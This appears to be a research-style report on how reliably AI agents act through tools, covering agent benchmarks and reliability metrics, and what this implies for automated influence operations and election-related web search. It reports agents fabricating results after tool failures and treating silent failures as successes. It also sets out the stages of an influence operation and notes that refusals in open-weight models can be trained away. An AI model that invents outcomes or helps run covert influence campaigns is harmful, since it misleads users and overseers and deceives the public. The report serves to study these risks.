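# How reliably AI agents act through tools, and what this means for autonomous influence operations

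## How agents use tools and what an influence operation requires

A language model on its own only produces text. An agent is a language model run in a loop that lets it choose actions, see the results and continue towards a goal. Agents now search the web, update business records, write software and post on social media. The same abilities could be used in influence operations, which are coordinated efforts to sway opinion or behaviour that hide who is behind them or how much support they have. Such operations long predate AI and have needed people to open accounts, write posts, answer replies and watch what spreads. An agent could take over much of that work, but only to the extent that its actions succeed.

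### The agent loop

The model in an agent never carries out an action. It writes a request, and other software does the work. Anthropic's *How tool use works*, a guide for developers who build on the company's Claude models, sets out a cycle that looks much the same in any agent:

1. The harness, meaning the software around the model, sends the model the user's request and a description of each available tool: its name, its purpose and the arguments it takes.
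2. The model either answers in plain text or writes a tool call, a structured request that names one tool and fills in its arguments.
3. The harness carries out the call, which might be a search, a database update or a post.
4. The harness adds the result to the conversation and sends everything back to the model.
5. The model reads the result and either makes another call or stops.

The result in step 4 is the model's only information about the outside world, so if it reads like a success, the model has no other evidence of whether the action worked.

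Many agents get their tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for discovering and calling outside tools. An MCP server offers a set of tools. A calendar server, for example, might offer one that lists events and another that creates them. The server usually sits in front of an application programming interface (API), through which one program sends requests to another. Anthropic's *Bringing MCP 2026-07-28 to Claude* (2026) reports that the protocol's developer kits were downloaded more than 400 million times a month, after a fourfold rise that year.

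The July 2026 rules in Model Context Protocol's *Tools* (2026) separate two kinds of error. A protocol error means the request itself was faulty, for example because it named a tool that does not exist. A tool execution error means the tool received the request but could not carry it out, and it comes with a message the model can act on, such as a notice that a departure date is in the past. A March post from Model Context Protocol (2026) describes labels that servers can give their tools to show whether a tool only reads data, whether it can destroy something, whether repeating a call is safe and whether it reaches outside systems. These labels are only hints, since a malicious server can label a file-deleting tool as read-only.

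An agent can also operate a computer by looking at the screen, as a person does. The harness sends the model a screenshot, the model replies with an action, such as a click at a given pixel, and the harness performs it. Anthropic's *Computer use tool* lists 17 such actions and describes ways they can go wrong. If the harness shrinks the screenshot and its code does not scale the coordinates back up, every click lands in the wrong place. For most actions, the harness need only return "OK", which confirms that it performed the action, not that the page responded. The model has to take another screenshot to check.

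What an agent can do depends on its harness as well as its model, and both MCP tools and browsers have gaps. In *Terminal Agents Suffice for Enterprise Automation*, Bechard, Marquez Ayala and colleagues (2026) gave the same models the same office tasks through different interfaces. One task was to order an iPad. The agent with MCP tools found the iPad in the catalogue but had no tool for placing an order, so it filed a support ticket instead and failed. The agent with a browser reached the right page but got lost in its layout. A third agent, which wrote its own code to call the platform's API, hit several errors and worked around them. Across all 729 tasks, agents with MCP tools succeeded 33 to 39% of the time, compared with 69 to 80% for agents with browsers. Bechard and colleagues attribute the difference to the narrow, off-the-shelf tool sets rather than the protocol, because a single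 general-purpose tool closed most of the gap.

### Posting a notice of a public meeting

Suppose a town clerk asks an agent to publish a notice of the planning committee's next public meeting on the town's social media account. The harness offers a web search, the town's calendar, a tool that publishes a post and a tool that lists recent posts. (The last two exist in much this form in the test environment of *Where Does Exactly-Once Live?* (2026), which has versions of Mastodon, Weibo, LinkedIn and X.)

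The agent first looks up the date, time and place. It may pick the wrong tool and search the open web when the calendar has the answer, or it may call no tool and make up a plausible date. *MCP-Atlas* (Bandi, Dumitru and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark of 1,000 tasks on real MCP servers, lists both among its types of failure. A search can also fail without any sign. *Silent Failures in Agent-Tool Interaction* (2026) gives the example of a database that returns the first 1,000 of 10,000 records, which the agent then presents as the full set. If the committee's March meeting is on the second page of results, the agent may announce April's as the next one.

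Writing the draft requires no tool, and current models do it easily. Errors at this step come from misreading, such as when the agent mistakes last year's agenda for this year's or misses a change of venue at the bottom of the page.

The agent then calls the publishing tool with the platform and the text as arguments. Some wrong arguments do no harm because the tool rejects them. For example, if a post is over the length limit, the tool returns an error, and the agent shortens the post and tries again. But if the agent names the wrong platform, the argument is still valid, and the tool publishes the post there.

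A timeout is harder to handle. The harness gets no answer, so the agent cannot tell whether the post went out. If it calls again, it may publish the notice twice, and if it doesn't, the notice may never be published. *RetryBench* (Liu, Liu and Lu, 2026) tests how agents handle this choice. The usual remedy in software is an idempotency key, a label that the caller attaches to a request and repeats on any retry so that the receiving system can recognise the second copy and ignore it. This requires the agent to reuse the right key, and small changes in wording can affect whether it does. The model GPT-5.6 Luna reused the valid key in 39 of 40 decisions when the task included a spare key described as an "Alternative key string", but in only 10 of 40 when the spare was described as a "Candidate recovery key". Two sibling models made no mistakes.

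The key has a weakness of its own when a language model is the caller. In *Verified Tool Calls Improve LLM Agent Reliability Under Non-Atomic Failures* (2026), the key *k* is a hash, or short fingerprint, of four things:

*k* = hash(agent, type of action, content, time window)

The same request in the same window always gives the same key. But if the model rewords the notice before trying again, the new wording gives a different key, and the platform treats the retry as a new post.

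The last step is to check that the post is live. The agent lists the account's recent posts, finds the notice and, ideally, compares its details with the calendar. This check can itself lead to duplicate posts. In the environment of *Where Does Exactly-Once Live?*, new posts on Weibo can take three minutes to appear in the list, and only Mastodon supports idempotency keys, which stop a repeated request from creating a second post. If an agent checks immediately, doesn't find the notice and posts it again, it creates a duplicate.

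Without the check, the agent relies on whatever the publishing tool returned, and a success message is weak evidence that the action worked. Bechard and colleagues found a real case in which an agent asked a server to let it act as another user, and the server returned the standard success code but changed nothing. This is called a silent failure, in which the agent treats an action as done although it did not have the intended effect.

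Kraishan (2026), in *Loud Failures, Quiet Failures*, measured how often agents notice a fault that carries no error message. Kraishan inserted faults into 24 multi-step tasks and had a separate model judge whether the agent treated the result as a problem. Agents did so in 91.3% of trials when the tool returned an explicit error, and in 58.8% when it returned a plausible wrong value. They also did so in 26.8% of trials with no inserted fault (the environments produce some errors of their own), so plausible wrong values raised the rate by only about 32 points, compared with 65 for explicit errors. The six models tested, including Claude Haiku 4.5 and DeepSeek-V3, were well behind the frontier by late 2026, and stronger models may notice more faults.

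An agent that misses a tool's fault may then invent a result. In *When Tools Fail, Agents Fabricate* (2026), agents asserted a specific result they had never obtained in between 6 and 26% of runs with a faulty tool. Telling agents to check each result did not help them detect more faults in Kraishan's trials, but in *Fabrication After Tool Failure* (2026), adding one sentence that named a failure state cut invented answers roughly tenfold. That sentence may have worked because it gave the model something to write in place of the missing value.

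### The stages of an influence operation

The town's notice names its sender. An influence operation may call the same publishing tool in the same way, but it hides who is behind the posts or makes a few operators look like a crowd. The content need not be false. In *How malicious AI swarms can threaten democracy*, Schroeder, Cha and colleagues (2026) want platforms to look for hidden coordination instead of judging what posts claim, partly so that nobody has to rule on what is true.

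In general terms an operation has seven stages, and the last leads back to the first.

| Stage | What text alone can supply | What needs a working tool |
|---|---|---|
| Research | Background the model learned in training | Current news and what an audience is now discussing |
| Personas and accounts | An invented identity (a persona) with a name, a history and a tone | An open account and continued access to it |
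| Content | Posts, comments and articles | Images, video and websites |
| Distribution | A plan of what to publish and when | Publishing each item |
| Replies | The wording of an answer | Seeing what people wrote and answering in time |
| Measurement | An interpretation of the figures | The figures themselves |
| Adjustment | A revised plan | Carrying it out |

Only the content stage can be done almost entirely by generating text. A model without tools can write a persona's life story and a month of posts, but a person must then carry out the other stages. A failure at one stage also affects later ones. If an account is never opened, its posts can't be published. If the measurement tool returns stale figures, or the agent invents some, later adjustments will be based on a wrong picture of how the audience reacted.

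Completing every stage does not guarantee an effect, either. Schroeder and colleagues cite the human-run 2016 Twitter operation of Russia's Internet Research Agency, in which 1% of users saw 70% of the content and there was no detectable effect on opinions or turnout. They don't attribute this entirely to technical shortcomings, and they note that the agency also wanted to spread distrust, but they use it to illustrate how cost, pace and slow trial and error limit human operators. They worry that "swarms" of agents with lasting identities and shared objectives could escape those limits by adapting in real time with little human oversight, a forecast that depends on the agents' tools working.

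### Degrees of human involvement

In the least automated operations, a person asks a model for fifty posts and does everything else by hand. With slightly more automation, ordinary scheduling software publishes the model's text at times the person has chosen, but no agent makes any decisions. In other operations, an agent handles one or two stages, such as replying, while a person approves each post or reviews the day's work. An agent might also run the whole cycle, while the person steps in only when something goes wrong, such as an account being locked. In the most autonomous operations, the person supplies only a goal.

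The number of accounts is a poor guide to how autonomous an operation is. A thousand scripted accounts that repeat one message involve less autonomy than a single account whose agent decides whom to answer and what to try next. Autonomy can also vary within an operation, as when replies are automatic but people opened the accounts by hand. When a campaign is described as autonomous, it helps to know whether people or agents opened the accounts, noticed when posts failed and decided what to change.

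Model Context Protocol recommends that a human always be able to refuse a tool call. People usually discuss this approval as a way to prevent harmful actions, but it is also a form of quality control. A town clerk who asks an agent to post a notice would probably see within a day if it had not appeared. An operator who sets only a campaign's goal and leaves the rest to an agent will not notice a similar failure unless the agent checks its own work. How much human labour a campaign can save therefore depends on how well its agent detects and repairs failures.

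### Ability, reliability and willingness

It is easy to run together whether a model can do something, whether it does so reliably, and whether it is willing. One success is enough to show ability. Reliability is how consistently an agent gets a task right over repeated attempts, and a common measure of it is pass^k, the probability that the agent succeeds in all of *k* separate attempts. If each attempt succeeds with probability *p*, independently of the others, then

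pass^k = *p*^*k*

An agent with a 90% chance of success on each attempt at any task has only about a 43% chance of succeeding eight times in a row on a given task, a measure called pass^8. Another agent that always succeeds on nine tasks and always fails on a tenth has the same 90% average success rate, but its pass^8 averaged over the ten tasks is also 90%. An operator can work around the second agent's failures by doing the tenth task by hand, but can't predict when the first agent will fail or on which task.

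Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, measure this difference with a consistency score of (2*p* − 1)² for each task. The score is 1 for a task that the agent always passes or always fails, and 0 for a task it passes half the time. The first agent in the example scores 0.64 and the second scores 1. Rabanser and colleagues treat consistency as one part of reliability, along with robustness when conditions change, predictability of failure and limits on the harm failures cause. Across 15 models and about two years of releases, they found that reliability had improved much less than accuracy.

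A model's willingness to do a task depends largely on its training and the developer's rules. Developers train models to refuse some requests, so a refusal in a test does not show whether the model could have done the task. Outsiders cannot always easily tell unwillingness from inability. For example, Anthropic lists a limited ability to create accounts and share content on social media among the limitations of its computer-use tool, alongside slow responses and misplaced clicks. The same entry mentions human impersonation, which suggests a deliberate restriction more than a lack of skill.

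To measure raw ability, developers can test a helpful-only model, a version with reduced training to refuse harmful requests. If it completes a task, the released model might do the same for someone who got past its refusals, but the test doesn't measure how often people get past them. Anyone can download the parameters of an open-weight model, then run and alter it without the developer's safeguards. Its refusals are little obstacle because users can train them away.

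## Tests on business and service tools

An agent can fail an office task by misusing its tools, or by using them properly and then mishandling the results. Benchmarks are now large enough to distinguish the two, and in 2026 strong models mostly fail by mishandling results. The same benchmarks are a weaker guide to how well an agent would repeat a task every day, because most report the result of one attempt and some judge only what the agent writes at the end.

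### MCP-Atlas

For MCP-Atlas, Bandi and colleagues connected agents to 36 working MCP servers with a total of 220 tools. The servers include Slack, Notion, GitHub, Google Maps, medical databases and several search engines. Human experts wrote and checked all 1,000 tasks, spending an average of 4.6 hours on each.

The prompts never name a server, a tool or an argument. For each task the agent sees 6 to 37 tools and needs 2 to 8 of them. The others are distractors, many with similar purposes. Nearly all the tasks (98.6%) need tools from more than one server. In one such task, a user researching advertising asks for the abstract of a 2024 paper by Jane Castleman, then for the start date and locality of whichever of the user's own campaigns had the highest engagement rate. The campaign records are in Notion, but the prompt mentions only an online database, and the agent also has tools for searching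 Slack, reading a memory store and looking up web domains.

The task's author splits the correct answer into separate factual claims, 4.7 on average. A language model then scores the agent's final answer against each claim as 1, 0.5 or 0. The agent passes if the mean score, called coverage, is at least 0.75.

The advertising task has five claims: the paper's title, its abstract, the three-way tie for highest engagement among the campaigns, the start dates of the tied campaigns, and their localities. Scale AI, whose researchers built the benchmark, shows how two models from 2025 handled the task. GLM 4.5 found the paper but searched for the campaigns in data about a construction company, reported finding none, and scored 0.4. GPT-5 found the Notion database, identified the tie, and scored 1.

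Meta's Muse Spark had the highest pass rate in the paper, 82.2%, on the servers as they stood in May 2026. Claude Opus 4.7 followed with 79.1% and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview with 78.2%. Claude Haiku 4.5 scored lowest of the 20 models, with 40.2%. GLM-5.1, an open-weight model, reached 75.6%, about the same as GPT-5.5. An incomplete answer can still pass, because an agent can miss one claim in five and reach the threshold of 0.8. With a threshold of 0.9, Muse Spark's pass rate falls to 71.2%. The choice of judge also changes scores by two to five points, which is enough to reorder the models behind Muse Spark.

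Scale AI has since added newer models to its public leaderboard. Muse Spark 1.1 leads with 88.1%, followed by Claude Fable 5.1, introduced in September 2026, with 87.2% and Claude Opus 5 (Anthropic, *System Card*, July 24, 2026) with 85.8%. Each of these scores has a margin of error of about two points. GPT-5.6 Sol has 81.8%. The leaderboard has no scores for Claude Fable 5.2, GPT-6 Astra or Gemini 4.

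Some of the rise on this leaderboard comes from changes to the test rather than better models. Claude Opus 4.5 once led with 62.3%. In April 2026, Scale AI changed the judge, began retrying calls after temporary server errors, and replaced a limit of 20 turns with one of 100 tool calls. The same model now scores 69.8%.

A model that scores well on MCP-Atlas can score much lower on business workflows. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2*, a product page from November 2026, compares current models on AutomationBench, which tests such workflows. Gemini 4 Carbon scored 53.9%, Claude Fable 5.2 51.4%, Claude Opus 5.5 42.5% and GPT-6 Astra 41.4%. Claude Fable 5.1 scored 31.4%, compared with 87.2% on MCP-Atlas. Fable 5.2 came out about two months after Fable 5.1, and its AutomationBench score was 20 points higher, a large gain.

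### Mistakes after the tools have worked

Bandi and colleagues had a language model sort roughly 6,900 failures by main cause, using a list of eleven causes. They classify four of these as tool-call errors and the other seven as cognitive errors, meaning mistakes in understanding the task or handling the results.

| Error | Share of failures | Example |
|---|---|---|
| **Tool-call errors** | **36.7%** | |
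| No tool use | 10.5% | The agent gives a historical date from memory without looking it up |
| Failed error recovery | 10.3% | It repeats the same failing call five times |
| Wrong tool | 9.0% | It searches Wikipedia for a fact that only an Airtable database holds |
| Malformed call | 6.9% | It asks for a column named "revenue" when the name is "Revenue_USD" |
| **Cognitive errors** | **63.3%** | |
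| Early stopping | 18.7% | It answers half of a two-part question |
| Misunderstood task | 15.1% | Asked for average revenue in December, it gives the year's total |
| Faulty synthesis | 12.0% | It retrieves the right rows, then averages the wrong column |
| Misread result | 7.6% | It takes the wrong record from a list of ten |
| Invented fact | 4.1% | A tool returns a population of 45,000 and the agent writes 54,000 |
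| Logical error | 4.1% | It has the right records but filters them by the wrong condition |
| Ignored constraint | 1.7% | Asked about premium units built in 2017, it queries all units from all years |

The two groups overlap. The example of an ignored constraint is also a tool call with the wrong arguments, so a judge that must name one main cause could reasonably put it in either group. The 63.3% figure therefore depends partly on how Bandi and colleagues drew up the list. In an older analysis on Scale AI's leaderboard, with weaker models and different categories, tool use accounted for between 47.5% and 68.5% of each model's failures. The most common problem was calling no tool at all, which accounted for 36% of failures on average. This problem persisted in some models, such as o3 Pro, a reasoning model from 2025, which called no tool in 40.1% of the tasks it failed in Bandi and colleagues'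 paper.

Claude Opus 4.7 stopped too early on far fewer tasks than Opus 4.6, but it made other errors more often. Opus 4.6 failed 232 of the 1,000 tasks, and Opus 4.7 failed 209. The published percentages imply that early stopping fell from about 84 failures to about 8, while faulty synthesis rose from about 20 to 52 and invented facts from about 5 to 17. One likely reason for these increases is that an agent that gives up halfway never reaches the last step, so it can't get that step wrong. OpenAI's models changed in a similar way, with early stopping falling from 41.4% of failures for GPT-5.4 to 3.6% for GPT-5.5.

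The newer errors are harder for a user to notice. A user who asks two questions and gets one answer can see that something is missing, but a complete answer with one wrong figure looks correct. An agent that has to act on that figure itself has no sign in its own output that it should stop.

### Personal applications

MCP-Atlas mostly tests whether an agent can find and combine information. To send messages or manage an account, an agent has to change things, usually in a particular person's applications. *MCP-Persona* (Wang, Niu and colleagues, 2026) tests this with 173 tasks on 12 such applications, including Instagram, Reddit, Slack, Notion, email, the Chinese social network Rednote and the office platform Lark.

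Real accounts hold private data, so Wang and colleagues built simulated versions. They sent valid and deliberately faulty calls to the real servers, recorded the responses, and had a language model write code that reproduced them. On 50 recorded calls to Lark, half of which had failed, the simulation gave the right kind of result 47 times. A simulation written from the documentation alone did so 29 times.

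The tasks leave out details that people rarely mention and that the agent can find for itself, such as a colleague's user ID. Wang and colleagues divided each task into checkpoints and averaged the scores. They used two measures, one comparing the agent's calls and results with the expected ones and the other based on executing the steps in the simulation. None of the 13 models in the main comparison, mostly from 2025, reached 50% on either measure. Claude Sonnet 4.5 did best, with 38.7% on the first and 41.5% on the second. The best score on tasks within a single social media application was 48.0%, by Qwen3-Max.

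These scores are averages of partial credit, so they overstate how dependable the agents were. Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored above 0.8 on only 10.4% of the tasks, and GPT-5 on 6.9%. An agent that finds the right person and writes a suitable message, but sends it on the wrong platform, earns credit for the first two steps even though the message never arrives.

In one test, the user wanted to send a polite request for leave to a supervisor, Song Ke, whose Lark ID was in the simulated data. The agent instead sent a message through WeCom, a different office application, to a recipient it had made up, and then finished. In another task, the agent had to convert a colleague's phone number into a user ID before naming her as a meeting's host. Weaker models skipped the conversion and put the phone number or an invented ID in the host field.

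The low scores have several possible explanations. Personal applications may be harder because much of what the agent needs is unstated. Claude Sonnet 4.5's mean coverage on MCP-Atlas was 69.7%, well above its 38.7% on MCP-Persona, although the first score counts claims and the second counts checkpoints. The grading may also be too strict: the judge's verdicts matched people's on 91.5% of 970 checkpoints, and some of its errors penalised agents for using an alternative tool that worked. The models tested are also old, and pass rates on MCP-Atlas have since risen from 59.5% with Claude Sonnet 4.5 to 87.2% with Claude Fable 5.1. A current model would probably do much better on MCP-Persona too, though how much better is unknown.

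### Scoring by effects

*DynamicMCPBench* (Kamiński, Galyukshev and colleagues, 2026) tries to judge agents by the effects of their tool calls rather than by their final answers or choice of tools. An agent first explores live servers in pursuit of a goal. When it succeeds, software turns the record into a list of effects that any solution must produce. A required effect may be a call with certain arguments, made through any of several equivalent tools, or a value that must appear in a tool's output. The list can also forbid effects, such as deleting the wrong file, and set the order of steps that depend on one another. Other agents then attempt the task in a replay, where the harness returns the recorded results so that conditions are the same for every model.

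Kamiński and colleagues ran 24 models on 750 tasks from 121 servers and counted a task as solved only if all three attempts succeeded. Qwen3.7-Max did best with 51.2%, followed by GLM-5.1 with 50.3%. DeepSeek-V4-Pro had 46.4%, Claude Haiku 4.5 41.1% and GPT-5.4 mini 25.7%. The comparison leaves out the flagship models of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, so the best agents of 2026 could score higher.

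Across all the models, the success rate fell from 39% on tasks that needed a chain of one or two tools to 23% with three or four and 13% with five or more. Tasks that involved choosing between servers and combining several steps were among the hardest, with a success rate of about 14%.

The scores are probably too low. When people reviewed all 750 results of Qwen3.6-35B, the strongest model that ran on local hardware, they agreed with the scorer in 74% of cases. They confirmed about 95% of the scorer's passes, so most disagreements were over runs that the scorer had wrongly failed. An agent that takes a route the first agent never took gets an error, because the replay has no recorded response for it. Also, 104 of the tasks had a reference solution that did not reliably reproduce the required effects. Without those tasks, every model's score rises by about six points and the ranking stays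 the same.

In the main test, the agent was given the tools it needed, along with others it didn't need. When Kamiński and colleagues made the agent search for the tools in a catalogue of 1,168, the success rate fell by 16 to 23 points.

How a developer divides functions into tools also matters, at least for small models. *MCP-GRANITE Benchmark* (Paschalides, Symeonides and colleagues, 2026) gave nine models that run on local hardware the same functions packaged as one, two, four, or eight to ten tools. Four tools worked best. With a single all-purpose tool, the agents finished 28.2% of runs without calling it. By contrast, Bechard and colleagues found that stronger models' success rates rose sharply when they had one general-purpose tool. A small model running on someone's own computer seems to need more help from its harness than a frontier model does.

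### What each way of grading misses

In the earlier example of an agent that has to publish a notice of a town meeting, a grader could read the agent's closing message, inspect its tool calls or look at the town's account afterwards. Each check would catch some failures and miss others.

MCP-Atlas grades agents on their final answer. This lets agents take any route, and it catches mistakes they make when combining their findings at the end. But if an agent reports that the notice is live, the answer doesn't show whether the post went out once, went out twice or failed without an error. It also doesn't show whether the agent looked up a fact, remembered it or guessed it. Answers can also go out of date. When Kamiński and colleagues repeated 938 recorded calls on live servers, only 33% returned an identical result, and nearly all the others still worked but returned something different. Bandi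 and colleagues try to avoid this problem in MCP-Atlas by choosing facts that should not change.

Grading by trace means comparing the agent's tool calls with a reference solution. *MCPAgentBench* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) does this for 178 tasks with simulated tools, and requires the same tools and, in most cases, the same arguments. This shows exactly where an agent departed from the plan, but it can penalise harmless departures. In one group of everyday tasks, each needing two independent tools, GPT-5 made the right calls 73.75% of the time. ItScored zero, as did o3 and o4-mini, on a stricter measure that also required both calls at the same time. These models probably called one tool after the other, which takes longer but produces the same result.

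A matching trace also does not prove that the action took effect. For the town's notice, the trace would show a call to the publishing tool with the right text even if the platform accepted the request and published nothing. DynamicMCPBench shares some of this weakness despite its focus on effects, because no server changes in a replay and the scorer has to infer the effect from the agent's call and the recorded result. The scorer also ignores the final answer, so an agent can retrieve the correct figure, report a different one and still pass. Such faulty synthesis became more common in Claude Opus 4.7.

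The third approach is to inspect the resulting state. In tau-bench (Yao et al., 2024), agents act as customer-service staff who talk to simulated customers and can change bookings or issue refunds. The benchmark compares the final database with the one a correct solution would leave. For the notice, this means checking that the right account has one post with the right details. Of the three approaches, this comes closest to checking for what the clerk wants.

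Even so, the final state shows little about how the agent reached it. If an agent changes a booking without first confirming the customer's identity, the database looks the same as if the agent had followed the rules. Rabanser and colleagues therefore had a language model read the full record of each tau-bench conversation and look for such violations. The most common were wrong charges and refunds. Checking only the final state would also miss a post that the agent published by mistake and then deleted, though readers may have seen it. An agent that does nothing also passes a test if the correct outcome is no change.

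All three approaches need a correct answer key. Rabanser and colleagues report that an earlier study found errors in 24 of tau-bench's original 50 airline tasks, including wrong answers and ambiguous instructions. They used only the other 26. On those tasks, the agents were much more accurate and their confidence in their own work better matched their results, because errors in the key had caused some correct solutions to be marked wrong.

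### Measuring repeated attempts

A success rate from one attempt at each task cannot show whether an agent would fail the same tasks again. Hence the use of pass^k, which requires every attempt to succeed and which Kamiński and colleagues credit to tau-bench. Two other measures ask less of the agent:

- **pass@1** is the chance that a single attempt succeeds. Averaged over tasks, it is the ordinary success rate.
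- **pass@k** is the chance that at least one of *k* attempts succeeds.

With independent attempts that each succeed with probability *p*, pass@1 is simply *p*, and

pass@k = 1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*

The choice between pass@k and pass^k depends on whether someone can discard failed attempts. A programmer who can test each attempt needs only one that works, so pass@k is the relevant figure. When an agent publishes posts or sends messages, every attempt takes effect, so pass^k is more informative.

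Suppose two agents have the same average success rate across two tasks. Agent A always succeeds on one task and succeeds half the time on the other, while agent B has a 75% chance of success on each.

| | Chance on each task | pass@1 | pass@4 | pass^4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent A | 1 and 0.5 | 0.75 | 0.97 | 0.53 |
| Agent B | 0.75 and 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.996 | 0.32 |

For agent A, pass^4 is the average of 1 and 0.5⁴, which is 0.53. For agent B, it is 0.75⁴, or 0.32. Agent B is slightly better if one success in four attempts is enough, but much worse if all four must succeed.

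In practice nobody knows *p*, and raising the observed success rate to the power *k* tends to give too high a figure. If an agent succeeds in *c* of *n* attempts, a better estimate of pass^k is the share of all possible groups of *k* attempts that contain only successes:

pass^k ≈ C(*c*, *k*) / C(*n*, *k*)

Here C(*n*, *k*) is the number of ways to choose *k* attempts from *n*. With four successes in five attempts, four of the ten groups of three contain no failure, so the estimate of pass^3 is 0.40. Cubing the success rate of 0.8 would give 0.51.

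An average score sets only wide limits on pass^k. Claude Fable 5.1's 87.2% on MCP-Atlas is consistent with a pass^4 anywhere from 58%, if it has the same chance of success on every task, to 87%, if it always fails the same tasks.

In DynamicMCPBench, the strongest models' success rate on a single attempt was 7 to 8 points higher than their pass^3, the share of tasks they completed on all three attempts. Qwen3.7-Max had a pass^3 of 51.2%, so its single-attempt rate was about 59%. If its chance of success had been the same on every task, its pass^3 would have been only about 20%, so most of its failures must have come from tasks that it failed repeatedly. But the benchmark's replay probably makes agents look steadier than they would be in use, because it removes delays, outages and changing data.

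### How much agents vary between runs

Pass^k does not show whether an agent that repeatedly succeeds or fails takes the same actions each time. *How Consistent Are LLM Agents?* (Yagubyan, 2026) compared the actions themselves. Six models, including GPT-4.1, Claude Sonnet 4 and Llama 3.3 70B, each attempted 19 tasks ten times, for 1,140 runs in total. The tasks involved areas such as contacts, calendars, email and product data. The ten simulated tools always returned the same output for the same input, so any variation came from the models.

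Yagubyan's first measure, tool sequence similarity, compares the order of the tools in two runs. It counts the fewest insertions, deletions or substitutions needed to turn one sequence into the other, divides by the length of the longer one and subtracts the result from 1. If one run searches, reads and publishes, and another only searches and publishes, the similarity is 1 − 1/3, or 0.67. The second measure, argument consistency, is the number of matching arguments at each step divided by the number of distinct arguments across both runs.

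Consistency averaged 0.87 for tool sequences and 0.69 for arguments, so agents mostly called the same tools in the same order but varied more in the arguments they passed. Vague requests, such as asking for help preparing for tomorrow's meetings, lowered argument consistency from 0.72 to 0.52. Of the pairs of runs that diverged, 60% did so within the first two steps.

Runs with different tool sequences were also less likely to be correct. When Yagubyan divided the results by tool sequence similarity, the more consistent group succeeded 90.2% of the time and the less consistent group 61.2%. Argument consistency had no significant relation to success. Yagubyan concludes that differences in arguments are harmless, and that developers could treat an unstable tool sequence as a warning sign even when they don't know the right answer.

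The conclusion about arguments may not hold outside this test. Two runs that publish different wording to the same platform share one of three distinct arguments and score 0.33, and they get the same score if they publish the same words to different platforms, though one of the posts is then in the wrong place. Many of the differences Yagubyan observed were trivial, such as "Alice" and "alice" in a search that ignores capital letters. With a live account, even a small change in wording can matter. For example, if a reworded retry gets a new idempotency key, the platform can publish the post twice. The finding about tool sequences is also a correlation, since a hard or vague task could make an agent both less consistent and less often right.

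### Whether reliability has kept pace with accuracy

The most direct evidence comes from Rabanser and colleagues at Princeton University, who found that reliability improved much less than accuracy. The models they tested date from early 2024 to mid-2026 and include GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.5 Flash. They used the 26 tau-bench tasks and 165 tasks from GAIA, a test of general assistance that involves web browsing and work with files. Each agent attempted each task five times. They also reworded the instructions, changed the format of the tools and made some tool calls fail.

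The overall reliability score, an average that excludes how much harm failures cause, rose moderately on tau-bench and hardly at all on GAIA. This may be because tau-bench's customer service tasks follow a fixed structure, while GAIA's open-ended tasks can go wrong in more ways.

The average combines measures that differ widely. Agents became noticeably better at estimating their chance of having succeeded, and the newest ones broke the rules of their task less often. Most already coped well with injected faults, such as failed logins and tool errors. Many still gave different results when an instruction was reworded without changing its meaning, though the latest models were somewhat better. Outcomes remained inconsistent across repeated runs of the same task, and small models were often at least as consistent as large ones. Rabanser and colleagues suggest that large models' runs vary more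 because these models have more ways to approach a task.

Some of the gap between reliability and accuracy comes from their consistency score, (2*p* − 1)², which is as high for steady failure as for steady success. If a model improves from a 10% chance of success on a task to 50%, its consistency falls from 0.64 to 0, even though the model is more useful and its pass^k has risen. Progress in consistency will therefore look poor while models are learning to do many tasks some of the time. The score was designed to measure reliability separately from ability, so agents may have become more likely to succeed several times in a row even if it stays flat.

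No comparable study covers Claude Fable 5.2, GPT-6 Astra or Gemini 4, which score high enough on other tests that their results could be different.

How much the gap matters depends on whether a person checks the output before it is used. Rabanser and colleagues point out that coding assistants became popular despite imperfect reliability because programmers review the code before using it. They argue that an agent that succeeds 90% of the time but fails unpredictably can be a good assistant and still be unfit to work alone.

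## Web search and planted sources

Web search gives an agent information newer than its training data, which any agent that writes about current politics needs. The web differs from the databases in most tool tests because anyone can add to it, including people who want agents to find and repeat their claims. In 2026, agents are very good at finding obscure facts. They do worse on current political questions, and worst on stories that only unreliable sites have covered.

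### Where a search goes wrong

Suppose a voter asks an agent who is running for governor of Arizona. The agent can make a mistake at any of five steps:

1. It decides whether to search. If it relies on memory, it may name the candidates from the last election.
2. It words the query. If it leaves out the year, it may get old results, and if it copies a false assumption from the question, it may get pages that share the assumption.
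3. It chooses among the results. It may prefer an encyclopedia to the state's official list.
4. It reads the page. It may overlook the date, or a note that someone has withdrawn.
5. It attributes each claim to a source. It may cite a page that doesn't support the claim.

The answer alone rarely shows which step failed. *AI and Elections* (2026), by the US nonprofit States United, tested ChatGPT and Google's AI search on common voter questions early in the year. None of the 402 responses contained a verifiable factual error, but ChatGPT left out declared candidates in 88.9% of its answers about races for governor. Every written answer about Arizona's race for governor, which had at least nine candidates, was incomplete. The choice of source is a likely cause, because ChatGPT relied heavily on Wikipedia for these questions and the answers almost never linked to the official candidate lists.

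An agent can also choose only from pages it can open. *AI-Amplified Narratives* (2026), from the Washington think tank FDD, points out that leading newspapers in democracies usually charge for access or block AI crawlers, while state media from Russia, China, Turkey and Qatar are free.

The citations meant to let readers check an AI answer often do not support it. States United describes a study, commissioned by The New York Times in early 2026, that found this problem in the AI summaries above Google's search results at rates of 37 to 56%, depending on the model. The study used general questions, so the rate for political ones could be different.

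### Anthropic's test of when Claude searches

Anthropic's *An update on our election safeguards* (2026) measures only the first step, whether a model searches the web at all. Anthropic wrote more than 200 questions about the US midterm elections, covering candidates, voting procedures, polling, dates and key races, and worded each in three ways. For example, one version asked who the candidates were, and another asked who had officially filed to run. With web search available, Claude Opus 4.7 searched 92% of the time and Claude Sonnet 4.6 95% of the time.

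Anthropic's test records whether a model searched, and from this Anthropic concludes that the models consistently direct users to current information. But a model can search and still give a wrong answer. In June 2026, *Chatbots and the Ballot Box* (de la Fuente, Read and Benzoni, 2026) tested six models with web search enabled, including Sonnet 4.6. The study asked 15 practical voting questions for each of ten states, in English and Spanish, and compared the answers with official sources. In English, 64% of Sonnet 4.6's answers were accurate and complete, compared with 89% of GPT-5.5's. Across all six models, 12% of English answers were outdated or wrong, and another 16% left out something a voter could need. Muse Spark twice gave the wrong date for Election Day.

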